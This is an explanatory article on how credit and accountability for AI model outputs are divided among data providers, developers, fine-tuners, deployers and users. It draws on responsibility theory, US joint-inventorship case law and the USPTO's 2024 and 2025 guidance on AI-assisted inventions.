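# Apportioning Credit and Accountability for the Outputs of Trained AI Models

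## Who contributes to a model's output, and what credit and accountability mean

Apportioning credit and accountability for the outputs of trained AI models means deciding who deserves recognition, ownership or payment for what a model produced, and who has to answer for it. The question comes up when a model helps find a drug or prove a theorem, and when its output injures someone. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, which are numerical settings that training adjusts over a very large number of examples. Nobody writes out the rules that lead to a particular answer. Many parties shape those weights and the way people use them. Patent offices, scientific journals, computer scientists and courts have methods for dividing credit or responsibility for a result among its contributors, and these methods often give different answers.

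A contributor is anyone whose work, data or decision helped produce the output. Identifying them requires tracing how a model comes to produce outputs.

### From data to output

Contributions to a model's output begin before anyone has planned the model. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a study of copyright along the "generative-AI supply chain", place writers, artists and programmers at the first stage, because their works later become training data whether they like it or not. These people are data providers, as is any organisation whose records are used in training. Someone then gathers the files into a dataset and filters it. This need not be the organisation that trains the model. The non-profit LAION, for example, curated the image dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many datasets don't record where each item came from, so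 the link to some providers is lost at this stage, before anyone tries to apportion credit or accountability.

The next stage is pretraining, the long first round of training that produces a base model. The developer, the organisation that trains the base model, chooses the data, architecture and training algorithm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers rent from outside providers. Staff watch the model's scores during the run and may stop it to change the data or the algorithm.

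The developer usually then refines the base model. Contract firms employ people to rate its answers as good or bad, and further training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. Developers also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation makes credit and accountability much harder to apportion, because the teacher's developer and data providers have also contributed to the student's outputs.

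A fine-tuner trains an existing model further for its own purpose. Lee and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, a chatbot that LMSYS Org made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on ShareGPT, a crowd-sourced collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna's answers therefore depend on contributions from Meta, the people who wrote Llama's training data, LMSYS Org, the people who typed the questions in ShareGPT, and OpenAI, whose model generated the replies. LMSYS Org then released Vicuna for others to fine-tune again. Lee and colleagues point out that "base" and "fine-tuned" describe how one model relates to another and are not technical properties of either.

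The deployer puts the model to use or offers it to users. It may be the developer or another company that builds a product on the developer's model. Deployers can influence the output by adding hidden instructions to the user's prompt, filtering inputs and outputs, and connecting the model to a database or the web. When the model draws on those sources, the suppliers of that material also contribute to the output.

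Last, the user writes a prompt, picks among the candidate answers, and often revises the prompt. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to see the user's part in the result: the user directs and the system responds, the system determines the output and the user only receives it, or the two work together, like a patron and a painter. They argue that none of these fits every case. They were writing about copyright infringement, but it is just as unclear how much credit a user can claim for a good output.

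Users can also supply training data for later models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, dated March 2026, tells individual users that ChatGPT improves through further training on their conversations unless they opt out. For business products and its API, OpenAI does not train on inputs or outputs unless the organisation chooses to share them. A chemist using a personal account may therefore be a user of this year's model and a data provider to next year's, while a colleague on a company account is by default only a user.

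Because the stages branch and feed into one another, a decision at one stage can change the legal position of someone at a distant stage. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on models that memorise their training data, points out that what curators include in a dataset affects what users can later generate, and therefore who may be infringing copyright.

### The compound example

In a hypothetical case, firm A trains a base model and releases it. Firm B fine-tunes the model for chemistry, using assay data (laboratory measurements of how substances act on a biological target) from hospital C. Firm D sells access to the fine-tuned model. E, a chemist, prompts it and gets a new compound. The compound works and is patented, but it later injures some of the patients who take it.

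| Party | Role | What it contributed | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | The base model | What to train on, what to test, on what terms to release |
| B | Fine-tuner | The model's skill in chemistry | Which chemical data to use, how to check the result |
| C | Data provider | The assay data | Which records to share, and with what description |
| D | Deployer | Access to the model | Who may use it, with what filters and warnings |
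| E | User | The prompt and the choice of compound | What to ask for, what to believe, what to test |

Real drugs also pass through a manufacturer, clinical investigators and a regulator, but the example leaves them out to focus on the model. The example is useful because a single output leads to both a claim of credit and a complaint, so we can ask whether the same people should receive both.

### What the words mean

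Causal contribution is the least demanding of the notions involved. On the usual test, a party causes an outcome if it would not have happened but for what that party did or failed to do. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), uses an example to distinguish causing harm from being to blame for it. A careful scientist gets a fly in the eye, stumbles and drops a tube of toxin, and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few would blame her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, her causal role would be the same, but the moral judgment would be entirely different. The chapter also describes a responsibility that comes with a role. It may be the scientist's job to keep the laboratory safe, regardless of what she did with the tube.

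Credit is recognition, ownership or payment for a good result. Accountability is the duty to answer for a result, and it may include sanctions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws partly on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question it, pass judgment and perhaps impose a penalty. A working scheme must therefore specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the compound example, D might owe the injured patients an explanation of its warnings, while C might owe a different explanation to the patients whose records it shared. Cooper and colleagues also note that the accountable party need not have caused the harm directly. A company officer may be accountable by position,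 and a firm because it can pay or is best placed to explain.

Liability is narrower because it is a legal obligation to compensate for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability and so lose sight of answerability. Liability and answerability can each be met without the other. An insurer can pay the injured patients without anyone explaining what went wrong, and an inquiry can get a full explanation from B without B paying anything.

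Ownership causes confusion because it relates to both credit and accountability. Owning the output, for instance by holding the patent on the compound, is a form of credit. Owning the model is a matter of control, which bears on accountability. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance, argue that nobody can hold a model's owner accountable for its failures without proof of who owns it. But proof of ownership doesn't guarantee accountability. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, lists "ownership without liability" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The term refers to the software industry's habit of keeping its rights in a product while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of service.

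### Thresholds, shares and the duty to answer

A rule for apportioning may determine who qualifies, how large each share is, or who must answer for the output, but few rules determine all three. Patent law's requirement of conception (forming a definite and permanent idea of the invention in a person's mind) and journals' criteria for authorship are threshold rules, which a party either passes or fails. Technical methods tend to produce quantities, such as the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a result when someone removes one contribution and keeps everything else. Such quantities can serve as inputs to a rule for dividing shares.

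Threshold rules and sharing rules can disagree even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose all five parties agree on a measure of influence that gives A 40 percent of the compound, C 30, B 15, E 10 and D 5. A rule that credits only people who had the idea of the compound in mind might give all the credit to E, who had 10 percent of the influence. A rule that credits anyone above 20 percent would credit A and C but not E. If the assay data came from thirty hospitals with 1 percent each instead of from hospital C alone, a sharing rule would still give hospitals 30 percent, but none would meet the 20 percent threshold. The result of a threshold rule therefore depends on how the contributions are divided among contributors, which is awkward for training data, where a very large number of people may each have supplied very little.

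The but-for test has the opposite problem, because if the compound needed all five parties, all five pass and the test doesn't determine their shares. Nor can each party claim the full value that would be lost without it, since the claims would add up to five times the compound's value.

The test can also excuse everyone. Suppose a rival's base model would have served B just as well. Then the compound did not depend on A, and A can deny responsibility for the injuries. If B had used the rival's model, the rival could have made the same excuse by pointing to A. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he answers that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. That seems right for base models, where close substitutes are common.

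Thompson also gives a reason why measures of influence cannot settle blame alone. He argues that the causal criterion only sets a threshold for moral responsibility, and that the degree of responsibility depends on whether the person could have done otherwise. Ignorance and compulsion can reduce it, but ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. His example is an oil company executive who contributed less to a disaster than the rig workers did, but who may count among its most important causes because the executive's failure was a dereliction of duty. Likewise, if B knew that the assay data contained no toxicity results and kept quiet, B might deserve most of the blame for the injuries despite having only 15 percent of the influence.

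### The problem of many hands

All this assumes that someone can find out who did what. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the difficulty of doing so "the problem of many hands". Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson defended personal responsibility, based on the causal and volitional criteria just described. He thought the Usual responses, which were to look to the hierarchy or to treat responsibility as collective, both distorted the idea of responsibility.

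Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, where it is another of her four barriers. As Cooper and colleagues recount, she found it at several levels: companies in which no one person makes all the development decisions, separate teams writing separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may itself be at fault. The most visible cause of a mishap is often far from the decision that mattered. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, because a system may include a pretrained model that is already the work of many hands. The harm to the patients might come from a gap in C's data, B's choice of what to train on, a weakness in A's model that B never tested for, a warning D left out, E's misplaced trust, or several of these together. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the cause as a technical challenge that people can address.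 That is plausible, but it depends on access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are made.

Better tracing would not solve the whole problem. Thompson argues that the harm done by a large organisation can exceed the sum of its members' faults, even after an investigator has blamed every individual as far as is fair. If so, shares of blame may add up to much less than the harm, whereas shares of compensation must add up to the loss if the victims are to recover in full. Thompson proposes appointing an independent, well-informed overseer in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and fix it. In the compound example, that could mean making D responsible from the start for collecting reports of injury and acting on them. Everyone would then know who must answer, but how to divide responsibility would remain unsettled.

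### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, responsible people exist but are hard to identify. The 2025 handbook chapter illustrates this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after a crew member left the doors open and someone else failed to check them. The designers had also made mistakes. Matthias (2004) made a stronger claim in *The responsibility gap*, that nobody is responsible for what some machines do.

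Matthias argues that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. An operator who then uses the machine accepts the consequences, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. This arrangement fails for a machine that learns while in use, because the machine changes its own rules and neither party can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The elevator is not broken; it learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. He concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, because nobody had enough control, and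 that society has to face this gap in responsibility because it will not give such machines up.

The main reply is that people chose to build and deploy the system. The handbook chapter compares them with a driver who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure. The driver could not control the car at that moment but is still responsible, because they knowingly took the risk. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon, or an owner who sets off in a self-driving car, cannot predict a particular accident but knows, or ought to know, what kinds of accident happen. Matthias partly anticipated this reply. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising their dangers, but he calls that "a different point", though it seems to be the one that matters for most practical purposes.

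His argument is also weaker for a model like A's than for his elevator. Developers mostly update large models in rounds, with testing along the way, so somebody decides on each release. But he is still right that people can learn what a neural network has stored only by testing its behaviour, and that tests miss things. The *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Harm from a new drug is hardly unforeseeable, since everyone in the business knows that new compounds can be toxic, even if nobody could have named this particular injury. A more serious limit for apportioning is that the reply needs only one responsible person to close the gap, so it does not settle which of the five that person is, or how much responsibility each should bear.

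The reply also works better for blame than for credit. D knowingly risked harm to patients, which is a reason to hold D responsible when they are harmed. D also knowingly took a chance that some customer would find a useful drug, but this seems a poor reason to call D its inventor. Investors are paid for taking such chances, but patents don't usually name them as inventors. If that is right, someone can be accountable for the injuries even when the discovery has no obvious author.

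## How patent law decides who is a joint inventor

A US patent must list the people who invented what it covers, and a court can strike the patent down if the list is wrong. Courts therefore have to distinguish inventors from the many people who only helped. Most of the law on this question comes from the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from all over the United States.

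Section 116 of the Patent Act (35 U.S.C. 116) requires people who invent something jointly to apply for the patent jointly. Under a 1984 amendment, they need not have worked in the same place or at the same time, made the same type or amount of contribution, or contributed to every claim. Before then, courts threw out patents simply because some of the named inventors had not contributed to all the claims, as Judge Pauline Newman recounted in her dissent in the Federal Circuit's *Ethicon, Inc. v. United States Surgical Corporation* (1998). That rule worked badly for large research teams. But Congress set no minimum contribution, so judges have had to work one out.

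### From the claims to the evidence

Joint inventorship depends on a patent's claims, the numbered sentences at the end that define what its owner can stop others from making, using or selling. The court works out what a claim covers and then whose ideas went into it. Contributing to one claim is enough to make someone a joint inventor, but contributing an idea that plays no role in any claim generally is not, however much it helped the project.

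Inventorship depends on who conceived the claimed invention. The Federal Circuit called conception "the touchstone of inventorship" in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994). Conception requires a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea is definite enough when a person with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan does not qualify. Conceiving a chemical compound requires knowing both its structure and a way of making it, so a chemist who knows only what the compound should do in the body has not conceived it. Joint inventors must reach the complete idea between them, but no single inventor has to have thought of all of it.

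Reduction to practice is the step from the idea to a working invention, for example synthesising a compound and testing it. Filing a patent application that describes the invention fully also counts. Someone who only helps with this step, after others have conceived the invention, is not an inventor. An inventor does not have to know that the idea will work, because finding that out is part of reduction to practice.

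In a law-review article on inventorship, Aaron Fellmeth imagines a researcher, Ian, who thinks of a compound and has sound reasons to expect it to treat cancer, but cannot make it. Rowena develops new techniques to synthesise it. Both are inventors, because the conception was incomplete until someone knew how to make the compound. If a standard method had been enough, Rowena would only have reduced Ian's idea to practice and would not be an inventor.

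The usual test for a joint inventor comes from the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998). Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, had designed a plastic lens for the eye with rounded loops that reduced snagging on delicate tissue. William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, suggested making it from a single piece of plastic. Pannu then patented a one-piece lens in his own name alone. The court held that a jury could find Link to be a joint inventor, and set out what lawyers now call the Pannu factors. A joint inventor must:

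1. play a significant part in the invention's "conception or reduction to practice";
2. add something to the claimed invention that is "not insignificant in quality" beside the invention as a whole;
3. do more than tell the real inventors what people in the field already know.

The last of these excludes people who supply ordinary know-how. In *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems Inc* (1997), the Federal Circuit held that Robert Hess did not become a co-inventor by giving the named inventors materials and suggestions for their device.

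The words "or reduction to practice" in the first factor are awkward because the Federal Circuit had written earlier in 1998, in *Ethicon*, that conception, not reduction to practice, justifies a finding of inventorship. Judges still repeat both formulas. The most sensible way to reconcile them is probably one the Federal Circuit had already offered in *Burroughs Wellcome*: experimental work can make someone a joint inventor if it helps the group arrive at a definite idea, but not if it only confirms an idea others already had.

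Joint inventors must also have collaborated, even if only at a distance. The law firm Finnegan cites a 1992 dispute over disposable diapers, in which the supposed co-inventor had known nothing of the named inventor's work and so had no claim.

Courts presume that the inventors listed on a patent are the right ones, and anyone who says otherwise must show it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. Because conception happens in the mind, and claimants may have a strong financial reason to remember the idea as their own, a claimant's testimony is never enough by itself. Other evidence must corroborate it, such as sketches, letters, dated notes or another witness. Courts weigh the evidence together under a "rule of reason" and do not require separate corroboration for every disputed fact.

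### Who had the idea?

In 1984 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome was looking for a treatment for AIDS. Its scientists found that AZT was active against two mouse retroviruses, but they had not tried it on live HIV. Samuel Broder's group at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a test that used live HIV in human cells. The company sent the group a sample labelled only "Compound S", and in February 1985 Broder's colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya found that it worked. Burroughs Wellcome patented the treatment and named only its own five scientists as inventors. Two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, later argued that the NIH scientists were inventors too, because until their test the company had only hoped the drug would work. Barr had a particular interest in this argument because, according to the Pink Sheet's *BARR LABS GRANTED NONEXCLUSIVE AZT LICENSE BY NIH*, NIH had granted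 it a licence to the drug on condition that the courts found NIH to be a co-inventor.

Burroughs Wellcome won on five of its six patents, largely because it had drafted a patent application by 6 February, two weeks before Broder telephoned with the result. The draft gave AZT's structure, the doses and the way to treat an infected patient, and the Federal Circuit held that it corroborated a complete conception. The judges accepted that the NIH scientists had used considerable skill and were not just a "pair of hands", but the tests had confirmed an idea that the company's scientists already had. Without the NIH scientists, the company might not have learned for some time that it had a drug. That would give them a much better claim under a but-for test, but it doesn't count under the conception test.

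The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to increase patients' T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The company could not produce any statement from its scientists predicting an increase before an NIH patient study found one, and the other evidence conflicted, so the court sent that patent back for further proceedings. Judge Alan Lourie dissented because he thought the increase was an inevitable result of treating HIV with AZT. He compared separating the two to treating aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism as a separate invention from taking aspirin for pain. His objection is strong because different inventors can mean different owners, and a seller would then need agreements with both to avoid legal risk.

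Timing helped the outside scientists in the Federal Circuit's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Inc. v. Ono Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2020). Tasuku Honjo of Kyoto University had discovered PD-1, a receptor on T-cells that restrains the immune response. Gordon Freeman of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Clive Wood of the company Genetics Institute found PD-L1, a molecule that binds to it. Wood gave Honjo the first confirmation that this binding inhibits the immune response, and Freeman found that several kinds of tumour carry PD-L1, which lets them escape immune attack. Honjo then obtained six patents on treating cancer with antibodies that block the interaction. He named neither Freeman nor Wood on any of them, and they had earlier left him off an application of their own.

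Ono, which held Honjo's rights, argued that the final idea came from mouse experiments in which Freeman and Wood took no part, and that a journal had already published their joint findings. The court rejected both arguments. It held that joint inventors need not take part in the final step, and that publishing part of a complex invention a few weeks before it is complete does not disqualify a collaborator's contribution. The claims of one patent covered only antibodies against PD-1 and did not mention PD-L1. The judges still counted the work on PD-L1, because nobody would have had a reason to block PD-1 without knowing what it binds to. They upheld the order adding Freeman and Wood to all six patents. Honjo had already credited Freeman as a major collaborator when he accepted his Nobel Prize in 2018.

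David Dorfman, a pathologist, examined the tumour samples at Freeman's request. The court treated the result as Freeman's contribution because he had directed the experiments, and Dana-Farber did not ask it to add Dorfman as an inventor.

*Hip, Inc. v. Hormel Foods Corporation* (Federal Circuit, 2023) concerned a patent on precooking bacon. Hormel's patented method first heats the meat gently, so that melted fat protects its flavour, and then cooks it in a hotter oven. David Howard, of an equipment maker later called HIP, said he had suggested using an infrared oven for the first step during joint meetings and tests. The trial court ruled that he was a joint inventor. The Federal Circuit reversed, finding his contribution "insignificant in quality" compared with the whole invention. The patent's description mentioned infrared heating only once, and a single claim listed it as one of three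 options, while microwave ovens appeared throughout. None of the patent's worked examples used infrared. The judges did not consider the other Pannu factors, because a joint inventor must satisfy all of them.

### What a joint inventor owns

An inventor initially owns the rights to an invention, although employees often sign theirs over to their employer. Unless they agree otherwise, joint inventors each hold an undivided interest in the entire patent, rather than a right to particular claims. Section 262 of the Patent Act allows each owner to make, use and sell the invention without the others' consent and without sharing the proceeds. Each can also license other people to do so.

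*Ethicon* shows how much power this gives to a minor contributor. InBae Yoon, a doctor, was developing a safer trocar, a bladed instrument for making surgical openings in the body. Young Jae Choi, an electronics technician, worked with him unpaid for about eighteen months. They parted in 1982, and Yoon applied for a patent without telling Choi. In 1989 Yoon's licensee, Ethicon, sued the rival firm U.S. Surgical for infringing two of the patent's 55 claims.

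Three years into the suit, U.S. Surgical found Choi. It paid him $300,000, and promised up to $100,000 a year for ten years if it won, in return for a licence to the whole patent. It then asked the court to recognise him as a joint inventor. Both sides agreed that Choi had drawn the sketches he relied on, but Yoon said they only recorded what he had told Choi. The trial judge believed Choi. Some of the sketches involved electronics that an expert thought only an engineer or technician would understand, and Yoon had altered and backdated documents. The Federal Circuit agreed that Choi had contributed to claims 33 and 47, although the lawsuit was over claims 34 and 50.

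Choi was a joint inventor of only two of the 55 claims, but that made him an owner of the whole patent. He could license U.S. Surgical to use the invention in the future, but he could not release it from damages it might already owe Ethicon. Ethicon still could not recover those damages without him, because all the co-owners must ordinarily join a suit for infringement. Choi would not join, so the court dismissed the case. The Federal Circuit applied the same rule in *STC.UNM v. Intel Corporation* (2014), in which a patent owner could not sue Intel because its co-owner, Sandia, had not joined and the court would not force it to.

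Newman's dissent in *Ethicon* seems right about how this came about. Shared ownership made sense when the law recognised only joint inventors who had created the whole invention together. In 1984 Congress allowed people to be joint inventors for contributing to a single claim, but it did not change the ownership rules, and the majority applied them to people who had contributed far less. One remedy would be to divide the patent, giving each inventor the claims they had worked on. Yoon tried to do this, but the Patent Office refused because of the litigation. Most companies solve the problem by contract before the work begins, which is easy if they know who will contribute.

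Leaving out a joint inventor can invalidate a patent. The Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026) concerned patents on ready-made railing panels. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm had suggested a fix for cables that twisted when tightened, and the patent owner, Fortress, later accepted that both were joint inventors. It found one and added him. The other, Hua-Ping Huang, had left his job in 2016 without giving contact details, and Fortress could not trace him. Section 256 of the Patent Act lets a court correct a list of inventors, but only after everyone concerned has received notice and a chance to be heard. The judges held that this included Huang, that nobody could correct the patents without him, and that the patents were therefore invalid.

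### Why a threshold, and why only ideas?

US courts accept only human inventors, as they confirmed in the Thaler cases, so to apply the test to the compound example, suppose that a human chemist, F, takes the place of the model. E asks F for a molecule that acts on a certain target, and F draws one and explains how to make it. E has it made by standard methods and finds that it works. If the patent claims only the compound, F is the sole inventor, because E supplied only a goal and a test. If the patent also claims a new treatment schedule that E devised, E becomes a joint inventor and, unless they agree otherwise, a co-owner of the claim to the compound as well. Staff at hospital C who only passed on their records are not inventors. If they had worked with F and discovered which part of the target to attack, their contribution would be much more like Freeman and Wood's.

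Nobody calculates how much each person contributed. Unlike CRediT, the list of contributor roles that many journals use, a patent does not record who did what. The best argument for this design is certainty of title. A company that wants to buy or license a patent can see from the list of names whose signature it needs, whereas percentages would invite a new dispute over every invention. The presumption in favour of the listed inventors and the demand for corroboration serve the same purpose, since they make it hard for someone to claim inventorship years later on their word alone.

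In practice, patent law gives limited certainty about who is a joint inventor. Choi surfaced ten years after he and Yoon had parted. Thinking of one of two alternative mechanisms for holding the blade in position was enough to make him a joint inventor of claim 47, but Howard's infrared oven, one of three alternatives in a claim, was not enough to make Howard one. The court decided *Ethicon* before it laid down the Pannu factors, and a judge could perhaps distinguish the two contributions by how much each mattered, but a research team would have struggled to predict both results. In *Dana-Farber*, where the trial judge's opinion ran to 111 pages, the Federal Circuit repeated that the law sets no explicit lower limit on a joint inventor's contribution.

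Errors near the threshold also have serious consequences. Fellmeth points out that a contributor whom the others leave out may lose all the financial rewards, and perhaps a promotion or tenure, however much time or creativity they put in. He also objects to the focus on claims, because lawyers or patent agents usually write them, sometimes years after the invention, and how prominently a contribution appears in them need not reflect its importance. The bacon case partly supports this objection, since the court measured Howard's contribution against the text of a patent supplied by Hormel, the party that had left him out. *Dana-Farber* weakens the objection, because the judges looked beyond the claims' wording to what the inventors had needed to know.

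The preference for ideas over labour is much older than the Pannu factors. Newman quotes an 1868 decision in which the Supreme Court said that an assistant should not be able to take the fruits of the originator's "ingenuity and toil". A patent rewards someone for disclosing a new and useful invention, and people who do routine work on it can be paid wages. Without such a rule, every technician who ran an assay might own part of a drug. But the rule also means that people who do difficult, uncertain work may get no share of the patent, as the NIH scientists found.

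Judges also have to decide what someone had in mind, which they can only infer from what people wrote and did. The long dispute over who first invented CRISPR gene editing in eukaryotic cells (the kind found in animals and plants) shows how hard this is. The Patent Office's appeal board had held that a March 2012 notebook entry could not count as conception, because the scientists, from the University of California and its partners, went on to report failed experiments and doubts. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the board had wrongly required the scientists to know that their invention would work, as Morrison Foerster's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP* explains. The court told the board to consider whether routine methods and skill would have been enough to make it work.

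Sherkow (2025), in *A “Bare Hope of A Result”*, objects that this makes the mistake the court was correcting. He argues that conception is a mental act, separate from the physical work of reduction to practice, so other scientists' success with routine methods is little evidence of what the notebook's author had in mind. He has a point, but a court that ignored such evidence would have to rely even more on the inventors' own accounts.

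The test does not assign blame and would be a poor guide for doing so. If the compound injures patients, naming F as an inventor on the patent does not settle whether F should be held responsible. F can conceive the compound before any patient has taken it, and the law treats the trials that follow as reduction to practice. People therefore learn much of what they know about a drug's dangers, and have most of their chances to act on it, after the conception that determines who invented the drug.

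## Whether model developers, fine-tuners and data providers can be inventors

In July 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents and named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the only inventor. According to R&D World, he credited it with a food container whose fractal surface helps with insulation and stacking, and a flashing light that attracts attention in search-and-rescue emergencies. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused both applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

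The case depended on the meaning of "individual," since the Patent Act defines an inventor as the individual who invented or discovered something. The Supreme Court had already held that this word ordinarily means a human being, and the judges found no sign that Congress had meant anything else. They declined to discuss the nature of invention or the rights of machines, as the law firm Brooks Kushman's *AI Inventorship and the Emerging Global Consensus* (2026) explains. They also left open whether people can patent inventions made with an AI system's help.

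Because Thaler named no human as inventor, the court did not have to consider whether building DABUS made him an inventor of the container and the light. Patents from 1997 and 2008 list him as the inventor of his "Creativity Machine", in which one neural network generates ideas and another evaluates their usefulness. But a developer who wants a share in a new drug has to show that they helped invent the drug itself, as well as the model that produced it.

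The rule also excludes companies, which the Federal Circuit had refused to treat as inventors long before DABUS. So in the compound example, firms A, B and D and hospital C cannot be inventors, but their employees can. If an employee of A were a joint inventor, A would usually end up owning that person's share.

### The 2024 guidance

In its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the USPTO tried to answer the question the court had left open. It accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor, but told examiners to consider only the people involved. Examiners were to use the Pannu factors, the test for joint inventors, to decide whether a person had contributed enough to an AI-assisted invention, even if only one person was involved. The applicant had to cancel or amend any claim for which nobody passed the test.

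A user could not qualify as an inventor just by giving the system a problem. Recognizing the value of its answer was not necessarily enough either, particularly if anyone skilled in the field would have recognized it. But a user might qualify by constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution, by improving the output, or in some cases by experimenting successfully with the output.

Under the USPTO's rule, someone who designed, built or trained an AI system for a specific problem, to elicit a particular solution, could be an inventor if that work contributed significantly to the result. Someone who merely owned or oversaw the system was not an inventor. The USPTO based its rule for builders on *Dana-Farber*, because Freeman and Wood became joint inventors without taking part in the final step. The comparison is imperfect, since Freeman and Wood had worked with Honjo and understood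 the facts that made the treatments possible, while someone who trains a model may never learn such facts, let alone tell anyone about them.

### Two worked examples

The USPTO published two hypothetical cases with the guidance. IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024) goes through the mechanical one, which concerns a transaxle, a part that combines a vehicle's gearbox and axle. Ruth and Morgan own a business that makes remote-control cars. They ask a free online AI system for an original transaxle design, and it produces a description and a schematic. The USPTO considered five scenarios:

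1. Ruth and Morgan try to patent the design as it stands. Neither is an inventor, because they only gave the system a general problem and received its answer.
2. Morgan builds the transaxle exactly as the schematic shows, from well-known materials. Morgan is still not an inventor, because this is only reduction to practice.
3. They ask for alternatives, choose one, find that it needs changes before it will work, and experiment until they have a good design. Both are inventors.
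4. They then ask the system what to make the transaxle from, and it suggests a conventional material. They are also the inventors of a claim to the transaxle in that material, because they had already invented the transaxle.
5. Maverick, the engineer who oversaw the system's creation and training, is not an inventor. The training documents came from many fields, and Maverick knew nothing of any problem with transaxles in model cars.

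Nobody could patent the design in the first two scenarios. Maverick's case was easy because hardly anyone would expect the maker of a general chatbot to share in a patent on a toy car's transmission.

The USPTO's drug example, *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, is a harder case. Marisa, a professor, wants a compound that acts on a mutated protein in prostate cancer. Lauren, a data scientist at her university, has used results from the university's earlier experiments to train a model that predicts how strongly a compound will bind to a protein. Raghu, an AI expert, uses the model to score about 20,000 known compounds, and Marisa picks the top six.

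In the first scenario, Marisa and her colleague Naz make the six compounds and find that the best one also binds to the normal form of the protein, which could cause side effects, so they work out how to change its structure. The USPTO concluded that Marisa and Naz were the inventors of the changed compound. It did not count Raghu or Lauren as inventors, because Raghu had only used ordinary skill to run the model and Lauren had not trained it with Marisa's problem in mind.

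In the second scenario, Raghu builds another model specifically for this kind of therapy, to improve a promising compound. Marisa chooses five properties the drug should have, such as how the body absorbs it, and defines the mathematical function that the model will maximise. Raghu trains the model on approved cancer drugs and fine-tunes it on Marisa's laboratory results. The model generates a new compound, which Marisa makes and tests. The university claims the compound exactly as the model produced it. This time the USPTO concluded that Raghu and Marisa were joint inventors. Lauren was still not an inventor, even though her model had helped select the starting compounds.

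Raghu therefore became an inventor of a molecule whose structure he did not know until the model generated it. The USPTO reasoned partly that the compound could not have existed without his and Marisa's work on the model. That but-for argument would also cover Lauren. She and Raghu differ in how specific their purposes were, which is a matter of degree. A fine-tuner might build a model for chemistry, for cancer drugs, for one family of proteins or for a single protein, and the USPTO did not settle how narrow the purpose must be for the fine-tuner to become an inventor. IPKat expected ownership disputes for this reason. The law firm Cooley (2024) advised companies to start by asking whether a system was off the shelf or bespoke, because owning it would not decide who was an inventor.

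The USPTO did not discuss whether the scientists whose experiments supplied Lauren's training data could be inventors. Most of these data providers presumably had nothing to do with Marisa's project.

### The 2025 guidance

In November 2025 the USPTO's new director, John Squires, withdrew all of the 2024 guidance. Under the office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), AI systems are tools, like laboratory equipment, software or research databases. They may generate ideas, but the inventor is the person who conceives the invention with their help. The Pannu factors apply only when more than one person is involved, because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. The USPTO has archived the 2024 guidance and both worked examples as no longer current.

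Rich and Borella (2025) see this as a change of emphasis, since the case law is the same and the new director wants examiners to read it more flexibly and grant more patents. They are probably right about the effect on examiners. But the new wording is stricter for someone who invents alone with an AI system. That person needed to make a significant contribution to each claim in 2024, but now must have conceived the invention with every element of the claim in mind. A patent may still be easier to get than to defend in court, because examiners presume that the named inventors are correct, and the only rejection the USPTO mentions is for applications that list an AI system or another non-human as an inventor.

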